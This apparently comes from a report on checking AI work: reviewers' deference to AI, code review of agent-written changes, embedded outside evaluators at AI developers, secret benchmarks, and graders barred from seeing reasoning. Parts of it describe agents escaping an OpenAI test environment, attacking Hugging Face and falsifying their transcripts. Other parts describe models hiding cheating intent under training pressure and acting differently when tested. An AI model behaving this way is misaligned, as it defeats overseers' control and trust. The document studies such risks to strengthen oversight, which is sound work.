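The inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the AI was right (R) and 20% of the time when it was wrong (W). If they would be right 70% of the time without the AI, it helps them as long as it is wrong less than about one time in six. With an AI error rate of 5%, they would be right 77% of the time. With the experiment's error rate of 30%, they would be right only 62% of the time, which is worse than working without it.

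This formula suits a doctor who uses AI to reach a decision, but not someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because then only W matters. The inexperienced radiologists would be useful teammates for an accurate AI and still miss 80% of its errors. The argument for forming one's own view first is stronger for the council's developer than for MASAI's radiologists, because she is mainly looking for faults in what the agent wrote, while they were mainly looking for cancer.

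It also matters how easily a person can test the AI's answer after seeing it. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot. If an agent reports that its tests passed, a reviewer can run them again. A claim that a new design will be easy to maintain is much harder to test. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI as independent checking becomes harder.

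Before seeing the agent's version, a code reviewer can read the original request and note what the change must do and what might break it. Writing the whole change herself first would be impractical. For the invoice program, she might list short deliveries, orders that arrive in two vans, and refunds. After checking the code against her list, she can read the agent's summary to find cases she overlooked.

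She should probably do the same before reading an AI reviewer's comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people reviewing code with AI help report a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. In the LeadDev survey, 74% always or usually had a person verify what an AI review tool flagged. That check catches the tool's false alarms, but a person who looks only at flagged code won't find what the tool missed.

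### When a signature is a formality

A person's approval is worthless as a check if she would have given it whatever the agent had done. This can happen because she has too little time. A reviewer with five hours a week for 20 pull requests has 15 minutes for each. If the number of pull requests doubles, she has seven and a half minutes for each, and the changes may be longer too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others.

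A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to object. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing company, in which 81% of teams admitted to merging AI-generated code they didn't fully understand. Teams that had one AI model judge another's code released code they didn't understand more often than other teams (29% compared with 15%). People may check less carefully once a model has approved a change, or teams with the most unread code may be more likely to use AI judges.

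A careful reviewer may approve a good change without comment, so silence alone doesn't prove that the approval was a formality. At least some human reviewers at He's company were still reading AI-authored pull requests closely. After allowing for size, they left about 9% more comments on these than on the same author's other pull requests that month. They also took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge.

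A company therefore learns little from counting approvals, as with the nurses' double-checks. It can learn more by occasionally planting a fault in a pull request, with a safeguard that keeps the fault out of the live system, and recording whether the approver stops it. If she misses most of these faults, giving her fewer changes to review would probably help more than adding a second approver who has the same seven and a half minutes.

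## Outside checks on AI developers: access, appointment and secret tests

AI developers make most of the measurements of their own models' safety, sometimes with the models' help. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads, based on ratings by its own models. Outsiders can check a figure like that only if Anthropic shows them data it normally keeps private.

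METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen some of that data. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a lot from the published version, so readers have to take much of this outside assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

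### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its work at OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

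OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

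For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (execution traces that include the agents' reasoning), which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

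METR then tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If 3% of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, the chance of finding all 100 transcripts would have been about 5% (0.97^100). Other evaluators could copy this check, which takes little work. It can't detect an agent missing from both the transcripts and the messages, though, and OpenAI had supplied both.

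The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. METR judged these changes small and obvious but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full. If they averaged 1.5 million words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation. The investigators checked what they could, found errors they had missed for some time, and expect that others remain. The analysis agents were not reviewing their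 own conversations, which should have reduced any leniency, but they may have shared blind spots with the agents they studied.

### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

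OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with the same concerns would have to treat them as a threat to her independence, even if she had taken no fee.

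OpenAI published its own report the same day. Both reports attribute the attack mainly to an internal research model, but OpenAI had drawn on METR's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the inquiries had been separate. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

On some matters, OpenAI was more critical of itself than METR could be. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. METR could not have established this because OpenAI's safeguards were outside METR's scope. For the same reason, METR did not test OpenAI's more reassuring claim, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI deserves credit for the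 admissions, but readers must rely on its word that it disclosed everything.

### Evaluators inside the company

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, shortly before a model's release, can also come too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, during development. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model alone.

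In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI developer to give outside *embedded evaluators* "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

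In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. Anthropic's employees can speak to the METR team much as they would to colleagues. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the middle level see more and don't need approval.

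METR doesn't need it either. Anthropic can require METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better for METR than the ones it had at OpenAI in August, which let OpenAI remove anything not already public.

They may also have been hard to win. As late as 5 October, both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

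OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research are at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is studying OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

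Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Evaluators approached by any other employee must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

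In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under one rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell the evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This warns readers, but they can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

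Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who believe the two have a reason to keep quiet, as WorldCom's accountants did.

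### Who appoints, who pays and who is told

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with no legal force. The heads of other companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

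The accord has four layers, which resemble the Three Lines Model with a board committee on top. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method.

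The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They are excused if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still can't find a suitable evaluator. Under the code, someone, such as a head of internal audit, is also expected to give the board assurance about how the company manages risk.

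| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider | What the outsider examines | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records from the agreed dates | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | The public, with limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Evidence on four agreed claims | The public, after any redactions |
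| White House accord | Each company | Safety controls and monitoring | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice | Each company | The model | The EU's AI Office |

In every row, the developer chooses who examines it. Pay arrangements vary more. METR refuses fees, which removes one tie to the developer but means it has to raise the money elsewhere. Anthropic directly pays another of its embedded evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet.

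### Access that depends on goodwill

Developers' main argument for controlling access is that the facts showing how risky a model is are often the ones a rival would most like to have. One measure they have discussed would stop an evaluator from working inside two developers at once, much as the Brewer-Nash model stops an adviser from reading the files of two competing banks. This would be expensive, because covering five developers with separate teams of six would take 30 people. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to divide its staff between them or stop working with one.

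A developer can also withhold information from the public while sharing it with the evaluator. When Anthropic published an assessment of sabotage risks in 2025, it shared both the full and the redacted drafts with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has seen both can tell readers whether the missing passages matter.

Good relations can also produce better evidence. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied roughly four times as many transcripts because METR had explained why the first set was inadequate. A company that admitted them only under a court order might have supplied only the first set.

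A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator back, and METR's footnote shows that evaluators think about this while they write. A law could at least guarantee access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. But if the developer still chose the evaluator, an evaluator who wanted more work would have a reason to be lenient.

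Gujarat solved that problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool, but it had dozens of audit firms that could all measure chimney emissions. Very few organisations can assess a leading AI developer, and they do different kinds of work. A regulator could still choose among the few qualified evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

The number of evaluators also matters. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. A small team can still investigate a few questions thoroughly if it chooses them itself. A developer that chooses the questions can direct the team towards areas where it expects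 to do well.

### Private test questions

Evaluators need to keep their test questions and answers secret from developers. If a developer trains a model on either, the model's score will overstate what it can do.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and in January 2025 several people complained publicly. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI as a check.

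A comparison with those 50 problems could reveal only a large distortion. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions the developer has. If it were equally good at the other 50, it would solve five or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a score that low would be strong evidence of distortion. But it would solve ten or fewer about 26% of the time, so a fall from 25% to 20% would be weak evidence.

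There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. A promise not to train on the problems also gives incomplete protection. Developers who can see them may, without meaning to cheat, choose training material or one version of a model over another partly because it suits those problems.

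Keeping a test private gets harder each time someone uses it. An evaluator normally sends the questions to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer could record them. Writing new questions solves this but costs money and makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

Models can also recognise a test without having seen its questions before, and Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. To learn how a model behaves at work, an evaluator therefore has to make the test look like work, much as the Houston laboratory slips invented cases into its examiners' ordinary caseload.

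### Graders that can't see the reasoning

OpenAI also withholds a model's reasoning from its own automated graders. The model usually writes out this reasoning before it answers. During part of the model's training, the graders, which are software or other models, score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Reading a model's reasoning might sway a grader, as the agent's log swayed Xu's judges, but OpenAI is mainly concerned about the effect on the model being trained. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, then does so, and the grader marks it down for what it wrote, the model could improve its score by being honest or by faking the result without mentioning it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions and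 still often cheated.

Like Crémer's argument, this one is about how the party under review behaves. The Hugging Face agents partly illustrate it. They wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts, and METR found that they put a lot of effort into working out how to falsify those transcripts.

OpenAI does have separate monitors read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it planned to expand this after the incident. This is safer because the monitors' verdicts don't directly change the model's score. But if OpenAI repeatedly changed its training until the monitors stopped flagging misbehaviour, it could still end up selecting a model that hides its intentions, though more slowly than if the verdicts directly affected the score.

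The practice has a drawback during training, because a grader that sees only a correct answer will reward it even if the model cheated to get it. OpenAI could give the grader a log of the commands the model ran, without its reasoning. This would expose some cheating but might also teach the model to disguise its commands. Apollo is examining four claims at OpenAI, one of which is that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its controls.
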